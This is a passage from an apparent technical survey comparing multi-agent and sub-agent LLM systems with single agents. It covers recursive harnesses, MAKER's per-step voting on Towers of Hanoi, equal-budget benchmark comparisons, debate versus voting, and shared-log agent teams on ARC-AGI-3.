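Other systems give each sub-agent a full harness instead of a bare model call. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), the parent agent writes a script that starts sub-agents with their own files, tools and plans. With GPT-5 throughout, this scored 81.36% on a set of 199 OOLONG tasks, compared with 71.75% for OpenAI's Codex coding agent. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, from 30% to 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that combines an RLM and sub-agents. That harness also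 saves memories, skills and prompts between runs, so the result doesn't show how much the sub-agents contributed.

### What recursion can do for long tasks

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* how much separate contexts can achieve in principle. Their model has a call command, which pauses the current context and opens a new one for a subproblem, and a return command, which closes the new context and passes only its answer back. To decide whether a player can win a board game, for example, the model could open a context for each possible move, and from there a context for each reply. Each context holds one position, and the paused contexts stay in storage.

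Let S be the longest context the model may use, with S at least the length of the input. If recursion can go as deep as necessary, the model can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in time exponential in S. A model that works in a single context, summarising or erasing old material as it goes, can solve only problems that need memory proportional to S. Theorists widely believe that this is a smaller set. Recursion to a fixed depth, such as the single level of most RLMs, can solve no more problems than summarising can.

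The theorem limits the size of each context but not the total work. The recursion may have to go exponentially deep, and a model that doesn't save its results may solve the same subproblem many times. The theorem is also about what a suitably built network could do, so it is compatible with Wang's finding that two existing models did worse at depth 2.

Training can narrow that gap. Yang, Srebro and Li trained the same small network in three ways on records of searches through 4 × 4 Go positions, then tested it on longer searches. It reproduced 38.5% of them in full when it used recursion, giving each subproblem its own context, 5.6% when it worked in one context and erased finished parts, and 1.0% when it kept everything in one context. For positions like those in training, the longest context was 54 tokens with recursion and 16,356 without it.

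Another experiment, in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Small networks learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. On records no longer than those in training, separate contexts made almost no difference. On records 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the network with separate contexts was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the network that had the whole record in its context. A network with the whole record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happens to match the answer in the training examples. It can't copy that value when a separate context leaves it out.

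Larger models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In an RLM harness, its scores on the long tasks rose with its training scores, while the plain model improved less. A loop that labels 100 questions at a time works equally well on 3,000 or 100,000 questions. An ordinary coding agent with sub-agents learned habits that stopped working on longer texts, such as handing out fixed portions of the text or copying out long lists by hand.

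The researchers then trained a model, RLM-27B, on simpler, artificial versions of the situations it would meet in the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the same model without this training and used about half as many tokens. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) also finds that an agent trained to delegate beats a model trained to work alone and then placed in a fixed scheme for dividing long documents. Some of the poor results with deep recursion may therefore come from using models that were not trained for it.

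### One agent per step

The most extreme division gives each agent a single step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system called MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An agent that gets 99% of moves right would on average make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

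MAKER therefore has several agents vote on every move. It keeps asking fresh agents until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong move. Take any sequence of votes in which the right move wins, such as right, wrong, right, right for k = 2, and reverse every vote. The wrong move now wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the reversed sequence has k fewer, so the original is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the right move wins with probability

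1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

For p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right move are 99 to 1 for a single vote, about 970,000 to 1 for k = 3 and 96 million to 1 for k = 4. Solving the whole puzzle requires all 1,048,575 moves to be right, so its probability is the probability of getting one move right raised to that power. This is about 34% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 4. Each move takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes, or 3.1 for k = 3 and 4.1 for k = 4, so raising k from 3 to 4 requires a third more votes. Raising k to 5 would give the same reliability as k = 4 on a task 99 times as long.

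Voting works well only if the parts are small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time with p = 0.99, about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and two agents would hardly ever agree.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, with k = 3. Each agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Reasoning models of the time, working alone, failed once the puzzle had more than about six disks.

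The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a pilot, the model answered 10,000 random moves twice and got none wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, especially before MAKER discarded the suspicious replies, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If the correlation between votes is 0.1, a thousand votes narrow down the answer no better than about ten independent ones. One bad step can ruin the whole task. If the model got a single move right only 40% of the time, the chance of solving the puzzle with k = 4 would fall from 99% to 16%, and a larger k would lower it further.

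Assuming two competing answers is cautious for a single move, because wrong votes spread over several moves are easier to beat. As with any majority vote, the right answer only has to be the most common one, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves this for any number of possible answers. MAKER also needs votes to match exactly, so it is unsuitable for patches.

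The hardest assumption to meet is that someone already knows how to divide the task. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out a long list of instructions, not devise one. In most real work the steps are unknown in advance, differ in difficulty and depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from tax, where an agent that puts a sale in the wrong category can distort later decisions about the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemption. MAKER is a cheap way to make a known procedure reliable. In a first attempt to automate the division itself, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to split up a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

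### Signs that a division is failing

Vague briefs cause many of the problems in dividing a task among sub-agents. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage with little further detail, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. The final report may still read well despite such gaps and overlaps, so a builder has to check each sub-agent's search logs to find them.

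A sub-agent that lacks context may fill in the missing information with something plausible. In one of Wang's depth-2 runs, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in a text. It returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics, not the ones in the text. The harness can make a large difference. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports results on StuLife, a simulated university year of 1,284 tasks, many of which depend on information from earlier ones. Agents with sub-agents scored 34.5 in one harness and 63.3 in another, and a system built around a searchable memory scored 71 to 73.

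Conflicting edits are mainly a problem in programming. Anthropic believed in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating as they worked.

| Failure | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague brief | Sub-agents interpret the task differently or answer in different formats | State the objective, format, sources and limits |
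| Duplicated work | The same searches or files appear in several logs, while other parts have none | Give each sub-agent a separate range and list what the others cover |
| Lost context | Answers ignore the user's instructions or contain facts from outside the supplied text | Repeat the instructions in the brief and require a quotation or line number |
| Conflicting edits | Each patch passes its tests but the combined version fails | Let one agent edit, or merge and test one patch at a time |
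| Too many parts | Token use rises with the number of sub-agents but the findings don't | Set limits by type of task, as Anthropic did |

When an agent fails at its part of the task, the builder can give that part to a fresh agent with the same brief plus whatever information seems to be missing. If agents with the new brief succeed several times where agents with the old brief kept failing, the old brief was the problem. If they fail too, the part is probably too hard for the model and needs a stronger model or a different split of the task.

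## When sub-agents beat a single agent at equal cost

Sub-agents are worth using only when they outperform a single agent that uses the same budget to work longer, check its results more thoroughly or make several attempts.

Sub-agents start at a disadvantage because coordination uses tokens that a single agent could spend on the task. The orchestrator has to write briefs and reconcile reports, and sub-agents have to read background that the orchestrator has already read. In an audit of all 400 files in a calendar library, this overhead is small compared with the tokens spent reading the files. For a repair to one leap-year rule, it could take more tokens than the repair itself.

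### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts throughout, in five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the harness joins together without comparing them
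- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between members

This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent arrangement | Worst multi-agent arrangement |
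|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
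| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Using several agents instead of one changed the score by −0.3% on average. The largest relative gain was 80.8%, on Finance Agent, and the largest relative loss was 70.0%, on PlanCraft.

The runs show why these two benchmarks differ so much. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the object. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since a lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. A finance question about a merger divides more naturally into separate jobs. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effects on its operations. A single agent working through these in turn tended to cover each too thinly.

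The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. But the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3, and they equate this overhead with up to 6.2 times the single agent's tokens. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team, although the two solved almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 46.3%). If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would also be almost the same. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence for the single agent, but part of their gain on Finance Agent may come from the larger budget.

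### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the 260 scores to predict when extra agents help. In its standardised units, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent score).

The predicted effect of adding agents is zero at a standardised score of 0.17, which corresponds to solving about 45% of tasks. Above that, the regression predicts that more agents lower the score, because there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

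The threshold is much less exact than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks. When the researchers accounted for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single-agent score alone remained significant. But that coefficient shows only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well, not that adding agents hurts performance on those tasks.

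The table shows the same pattern without a regression. Single agents scored between 31.8% and 34.9% on three benchmarks, yet the best team beat the single agent by a relative 81% on one of them, 9% on another and 2% on the third. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but whether a team can improve on it depends on how the task divides.

The regression explains 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Little of this has to do with coordination, since a version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The regression picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version based on capability alone. However, those configurations come from the same six benchmarks, and the regression predicted scores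 poorly when the researchers left out a whole benchmark. It can be used to choose a default arrangement for tasks much like these six, but not to forecast how a team will do on a new kind of work.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a centralised team, whose orchestrator checks the work, amplifies them 4.4 times. Both figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, rather than how often agents fail. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. The results for independent agents are also weak evidence about best-of-N, because the harness doesn't choose between the answers.

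### Building whole programs

Most bug reports in SWE-bench need only a few changed lines, so there is little work to divide among sub-agents. Writing a whole program should suit them better. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, drew 30 such tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and ran them in OpenAI's Codex. NL2Repo gives the agent a written description of a Python library to build. ProgramBench also supplies a reference program, a working version of what the agent has to build, so the agent can try out inputs and see the correct output. Hidden tests determine the score in both. The agent worked either alone or with permission to start up to 20 sub-agents, in which case it typically started 7 to 10.

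| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with sub-agents | Cost alone | Cost with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect differences in token use. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, where the score rose from 13.0% to 87.7%. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. If that noise is normally distributed, the 1.2-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol is about one standard error, but sub-agents scored higher in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect.

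At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the agent with sub-agents on both benchmarks. After $3 on ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 67.6% alone, but with sub-agents it didn't yet have a program that passed any tests. Using cheaper sub-agents still cost more than running a single agent and scored 2 points lower. Lyu and colleagues studied only compute spent within a single run, so they didn't test whether three separate attempts would have been a better use of the money.

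Sub-agents cut the average run on NL2Repo from 27 minutes to 19, but saved no time on ProgramBench with the same model. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none pass until the file connecting the parts is written, and the main agent wrote that file later when it was also managing sub-agents.

### One task, four results

On ProgramBench, the gains from sub-agents were larger on hard tasks. In one of these, atlas, the agent must rebuild a tool for managing database schemas. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests when working alone and 77% with sub-agents. This looks like strong evidence for dividing the work.

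Lyu and colleagues then reran the single agent with one more sentence in its prompt, an instruction to try every command and option of the reference program before writing anything, record the exact outputs, and check its own program against all of them before finishing. Its pass rate rose 28 points to 75%, compared with the 30 points that sub-agents had added. So most of the original gap arose because the single agent stopped checking too soon. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, passed 88% alone without the extra sentence, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

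Atlas is an unusually clear case. Across 16 hard tasks, the sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points while costing 50% more, and sub-agents raised it by 8.8 points while costing 275% more. But the median gain was only 1.3 points for the sentence and 4.9 for sub-agents, so the sentence helped a few tasks a lot and the typical task very little. With the two later models, the sentence made almost no difference. It also depends on having a reference program. On four NL2Repo tasks, the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the written specification, and the agent did worse on all four.

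### Three reasons why sub-agents help

The atlas result is an example of what Lyu and colleagues call self-checking. They read 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks and found that every run ended right after a check passed, and that the check was often narrow. While rebuilding another database tool, the agent never tested its program on an actual database. Sub-agents add checking because each tests its own part. The researchers tested this explanation with the added sentence, which increases checking without adding agents.

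The researchers also tested the effect of fresh context. A single agent that has worked for many hours tends to keep adjusting the same code. They took the code from long single-agent runs after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways. One agent resumed its old conversation, and the other started with an empty one and cleared it every three hours. The fresh agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but its final score was clearly higher in only one. In that comparison, the resumed agent had spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. Sub-agents that started from the same code raised the score sooner, but for the same money they did no better than the fresh single agent.

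The last explanation, modular code, rests on observation alone. Sub-agents produce more files and shorter functions because each has its own part to write. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the agents working together wrote 22 files. Delta was also the only one of three very long tasks on which sub-agents finished clearly ahead at equal cost. The researchers also told a single agent on delta to divide the work into modules and test each one. That instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the sub-agents' lead after four hours, so either it produced less modular code than real sub-agents do or something else was helping the sub-agents.

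Modules can also fail to work together. On a Solidity compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 tests but missed the error, because they all used one-line programs. On an interpreter for the language Lua, different sub-agents wrote the standard libraries, but none wrote the interface that two of the libraries needed to call back into the interpreter. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the sub-agents' version failed.

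### Debating and voting on the same budget

In many multi-agent systems, the agents all work on the same question and exchange answers or intermediate results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared five such designs with a single agent on questions that require several linked facts. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent over four models and two benchmarks.

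| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent led from 500 tokens up, though debate had almost caught up by 5,000. Most of the teams' lead at 100 tokens comes from the two Gemini models, whose thinking limits Tran and Kiela found unreliable. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents working in sequence scored 65.4% with a nominal limit of 100 tokens and 69.1% with 10,000, so the lower limit probably didn't restrict their thinking. The limit also doesn't count prompts and final answers, and a team has more of both.

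Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose one agent reads the full context and a second agent sees only a message based on it. Anyone with the full context could write the same message and apply the second agent's decision rule, so the best decision from the full context is at least as good as the best from the message. This holds for ideal readers, but real models can lose track of a long or messy context, and then a message that filters it may help. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the agents working in sequence outperformed the single agent, which still did better when only 30% was replaced.

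Many studies that favour teams have compared them with a weak baseline, such as a single quick answer. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies, including those of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela. In 123 comparisons where a team beat a single quick answer, the study also reported a vote or similar choice among several independent answers. The team's advantage disappeared against this stronger baseline in 53 of them. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over the agents' five opening answers 74.7%. The discussion therefore used more compute and made the result worse.

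A five-agent debate costs as much as far more than five answers, because every agent also reads what the others wrote. For K agents and T rounds, *PACE* gives the equivalent number of independent answers as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

where r is the share of an independent attempt's tokens that belong to the answer and not the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 15 + 20 = 35. The fair comparison is then a vote over 35 answers.

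Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, an old and weak model. Debate scored 56.7% on a test of general knowledge, about 1.5 points below the estimate for voting with equal compute, which is well within the noise. The debaters all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Six of the nine studies in the audit set out to question multi-agent systems, so the audit isn't a neutral sample.

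*PACE* also helps explain why there is no universal 45% threshold. If a round of debate corrects a wrong agent with probability r and misleads a right one with probability d, it helps only when accuracy is below r ÷ (r + d), the same condition as for revising an answer. A threshold of 45% means r is about 0.8 times d. A good test suite can block harmful changes, which lowers d and moves the threshold towards 100%.

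### Splitting information that belongs together

Dividing an easy task between agents sometimes makes it hard. For *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 puzzles that most of the models could solve well alone. A single agent saw the whole puzzle, answered and had one chance to revise. In the other condition, two copies of the model each saw half of the puzzle and could exchange up to 50 messages. Success rates fell by about half for the weakest models when the puzzle was split, and fell somewhat even for the strongest. The drop was largest on spatial puzzles, where two agents may describe the same grid with different coordinates.

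The pairs failed when agents stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepted the partner's answer without recomputing it. Adding four instructions, one for each failure, recovered about 38% of the loss. This wasn't an equal-cost test, but it probably favoured the pairs because they had many more chances to revise.

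In a task in *PACE*, splitting information among agents used more tokens and produced worse answers. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. The clues they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate. Six other clues pointed to the right one, but each agent had only two of them. After a debate that used 23,604 tokens, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A single copy of the same model with all the clues used 777 tokens and chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

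The audit of the calendar library avoids this problem as long as each faulty rule is visible within one file. If the fault is that two files use different rules, and a different sub-agent reads each file, neither sub-agent will notice the mismatch unless both report the rules they found.

### A theoretical threshold

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive a condition under which many weak agents beat one strong agent for the same total compute. In their main model, agents vote on a yes-or-no question in groups of b. Each group passes its majority decision to the next level, where decisions again form groups of b. An agent's edge is how far its accuracy exceeds chance. For a single agent, the edge grows as compute to the power β. In the tree, each level multiplies a small edge by

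α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g).

Here γ is the fraction of the edge that survives being passed on in a message, ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and g is the gain from a majority vote of b independent voters, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for five. Each level multiplies the number of agents by b, so the edge grows as the number of agents to the power s = log α ÷ log b. The tree wins if s is greater than β, provided the budget is large enough and accuracy hasn't levelled off.

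With groups of five, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α is 1.53 and s is 0.26, so the tree beats a single agent only if doubling the single agent's compute raises its edge by less than about 20%. If the errors are more strongly correlated, with ρ = 0.6, s falls to 0.12 and the limit falls to about 9%. If messages also lose more information, with γ = 0.7, α drops below 1, so every level weakens the signal and a deep enough tree does no better than chance. Even with independent errors and perfect messages, s stays below 0.5.

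Liu and colleagues checked the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions. The theory explains that copies of one model gain so little from voting or debating because they tend to make the same mistakes. It doesn't cover teams whose members do different parts of a task, such as those on Finance Agent.

### Where sub-agents win, and why studies disagree

The clearest example of sub-agents doing better with less compute comes from small models. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tools for web search, running code and reading files. The model solved 40.0% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition when it used the tools itself, and 55.0% when it handed each tool call to a sub-agent. On graduate-level science questions, delegating raised its score from 45.5% to 58.6%. The setup with sub-agents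 also used about 43% fewer tokens, because the single agent reread its whole history at every step, while the delegating model read a short summary of the results so far. The researchers added the summary and the sub-agents together and didn't test a single agent with the same kind of summary, so the summary may account for most of the improvement.

As with Recursive Language Models, much of the gain probably comes from keeping material out of the main context window. Tran and Kiela's questions needed no tools and fit easily in one context, so sub-agents had nothing to keep out.

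The strength of sub-agents matters more when they do more of the work. Żywot and colleagues found that a good orchestrator matters much more than good sub-agents, but their sub-agents only run a search or a piece of code. With reasoning turned on in an 8B orchestrator, sub-agents with 1.7B and 8B weights gave the same score on a benchmark of everyday research tasks. In Kim and colleagues' study, sub-agents do much of the research themselves, and on BrowseComp-Plus strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. Lyu and colleagues' cheap sub-agents also had substantial work to do, writing parts of programs, and they lowered the score.

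Whether sub-agents beat a single agent depends as much on the budget as on the task. Comparing them at equal time favours sub-agents, because ten of them can spend ten times as much in an hour as one agent. When costs are equal but small, the single agent has the advantage, because the team spends part of its budget on briefs and shared reading before it produces anything. On delta, the single agent led for the first several hours' worth of spending, and the sub-agents overtook it late.

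Coding is usually harder to divide among sub-agents than research, but some programs are large enough to split. Lyu and colleagues note that 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in 2026. The agents could check their compiler against GCC, an established one, and this kind of reference program also made checking very effective on atlas.

### Deciding whether to use sub-agents

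A builder can settle most cases before starting a single sub-agent.

1. **Improve the single agent.** Tell it what to check its work against, and make sure that it doesn't stop while checks are still missing. If it slows down on a long task, start a new session on the same files. Give it the budget that the team would have.
2. **Look for parts that don't depend on one another.** If each step needs the result of the last, as in PlanCraft, keep one agent. Do the same if the parts share information that one agent could hold.
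3. **Look at what fills the context window.** If the task requires reading far more than fits, or if tool results crowd out the instructions, let sub-agents do the reading and return short reports. Also test a single agent that keeps a short summary of its results, which may be enough.
4. **Decide whether time or money matters more.** Sub-agents can be worth several times the cost when someone is waiting for the result. But first find out whether the work of combining the parts takes up the time saved.
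5. **Run a pilot at equal cost.** If the task has a reliable verifier, include best-of-N, since several attempts by single agents may beat one attempt by a team. With run-to-run noise like that on ProgramBench, one run of each method on 30 tasks can detect only gains of more than about 3 points.
6. **Repeat the pilot when the model changes.** On the 16 hard programming tasks, the average gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

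One agent should repair the calendar library's leap-year rule. Sub-agents can read all 400 files for the audit, but they should report every date rule they find, not only the faulty ones, so that one agent can compare the rules.

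## Teams of agents that share findings as they work

Suppose ten agents are repairing the calendar bug as a team, each working on the whole task, and one posts that correcting a second copy of the leap-year rule makes all the tests pass. The other nine can start from that repair instead of looking for the second copy themselves. Evolutionary search also passes on good programs, but a fixed procedure determines what each attempt sees. In a team, the agents decide what to read, what to copy and when to change direction. But reading takes tokens, and agents that read the same posts may stop exploring different ideas. As before, the control is the best result from the same number of independent agents.

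### A shared log and a rule for copying

Park and colleagues tested a very simple kind of team. All the agents run the same model with the same prompt and share one set of files, but each has its own context window and scratch folder. None of them has a special role or gives orders. The prompt asks each agent to do the following:

1. Claim a numbered slot, write down an approach, and change it if an agent with a lower number has already chosen it.
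2. Score every change with the task's own feedback and record the score in a shared log.
3. Post findings with evidence, including failures, and spend some effort trying to disprove the leading idea.
4. Copy a teammate's approach only if its measured score is clearly better, if one's own approach is blocked, or if time is running out. Even then, keep one real difference.
5. After three attempts in a row without improvement, switch to a different kind of approach that no active teammate is using.

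The harness enforces only the slots, since two agents can't create the same folder. The rest is advice that an agent may ignore.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system with shared folders for past attempts, notes and reusable procedures. Its harness also interrupts the agents with reminders to write a short reflection after every evaluation and tidy up the notes after every ten. After five evaluations without improvement, it prompts the agent to try something fundamentally different.

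### Five agents against 33

Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Each game has 6 to 10 levels and comes without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. On each level, every agent could make up to five times as many moves as the human baseline. A team solved a game if any one member cleared all the game's levels. For each game, the researchers ran 64 solo trials and 20 trials at each team size.

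Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of three solo agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took the best of 13 solo agents to match a team of three, and the best of 33 to match a team of five. The table shows the only four games that any team of five solved. The figures for the best of 5 and the best of 33 come from applying the pass@k estimator to the 64 solo trials.

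| Game | Solo successes in 64 trials | Best of 5 solo | Best of 33 solo | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 51.6% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 51.6% | 15% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Average over all 25 games | | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The 33 solo agents would match the team's average, but they would solve AR25 and SB26 much more often and never solve LP85. The number 33 is also fragile, because it depends on a single solo success on each of AR25 and SB26. One more success on AR25 would have made it 26, and one fewer would have made it 64. The comparison with five solo agents is more reliable, because most of the team's lead there comes from large differences on FT09 and LP85.

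ARC-AGI-3 also has an official score that rewards clearing levels in few moves. The average member of a team of five scored 8.9% on it, well above the average solo agent (3.8%) and about the same as the best of five solo agents (8.8%), so the team's lead doesn't come only from picking its best member.

Sharing findings helped only after each agent had written about 400,000 output tokens. Before that, independent agents did better. By the end, the teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of solo agents. Matching a team of five with more solo agents would have taken 4.9 times the team's tokens, although this figure depends on the same uncertain estimate of 33.

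### Whether LP85 shows a new capability

LP85 looks like a new capability, because 64 solo agents all failed and 13 of 20 teams succeeded. But no successes in 64 trials doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If a solo agent succeeds with probability p, all 64 trials fail with probability (1 − p)^64. This is 5% when p is about 4.6%, so at the 95% level the true rate could be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, the best of five solo agents would succeed

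1 − (1 − 0.046)^5 ≈ 21%

of the time. The team's advantage survives this correction. If teams succeeded only 21% of the time, 13 or more successes in 20 trials would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

Park and colleagues' trials don't show their further claim that no single agent can solve LP85. If solo agents succeed 4.6% of the time, 23 of them would have a 65% chance of at least one success, the same as the team. If they succeed 1% of the time, it would take 105. The team had only five agents, so its advantage may be greater efficiency.

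Giving a solo agent more moves did not make up for its lack of teammates. With five times the usual budget, its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%, even counting individual levels. But five agents sharing one agent's budget never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. Stronger models can also solve these games without a team, and Park and colleagues report that newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark.

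### What agents take from one another

On two longer tasks, the agents' logs show how sharing helped. In the first, agents write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest rectangle it can, and the score is the fraction of the rectangle that the tiles cover. With Sonnet 4.6 and a three-hour limit, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best of 60 solo agents scored 0.883. Both groups had 60 agents in total, so comparing their best scores is fair.

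In the winning team, one agent noticed that placing tiles as low as possible left gaps that no later tile could fill. It proposed choosing positions where a tile touches as many others as possible, but its version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to consider every rotation of a tile. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. Other teams had considered a similar search but ran into the time limit.

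Park and colleagues also ran two four-agent teams and 12 solo agents for up to 72 hours with each of two models. The best Opus 4.6 team scored 0.922 and the best solo agent 0.893. For Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.910 and 0.891. The best Sonnet team scored lower than the best three-hour team, probably because there were only two long team runs to choose from. These scores are all from the best runs, so they don't show what a typical team achieves.

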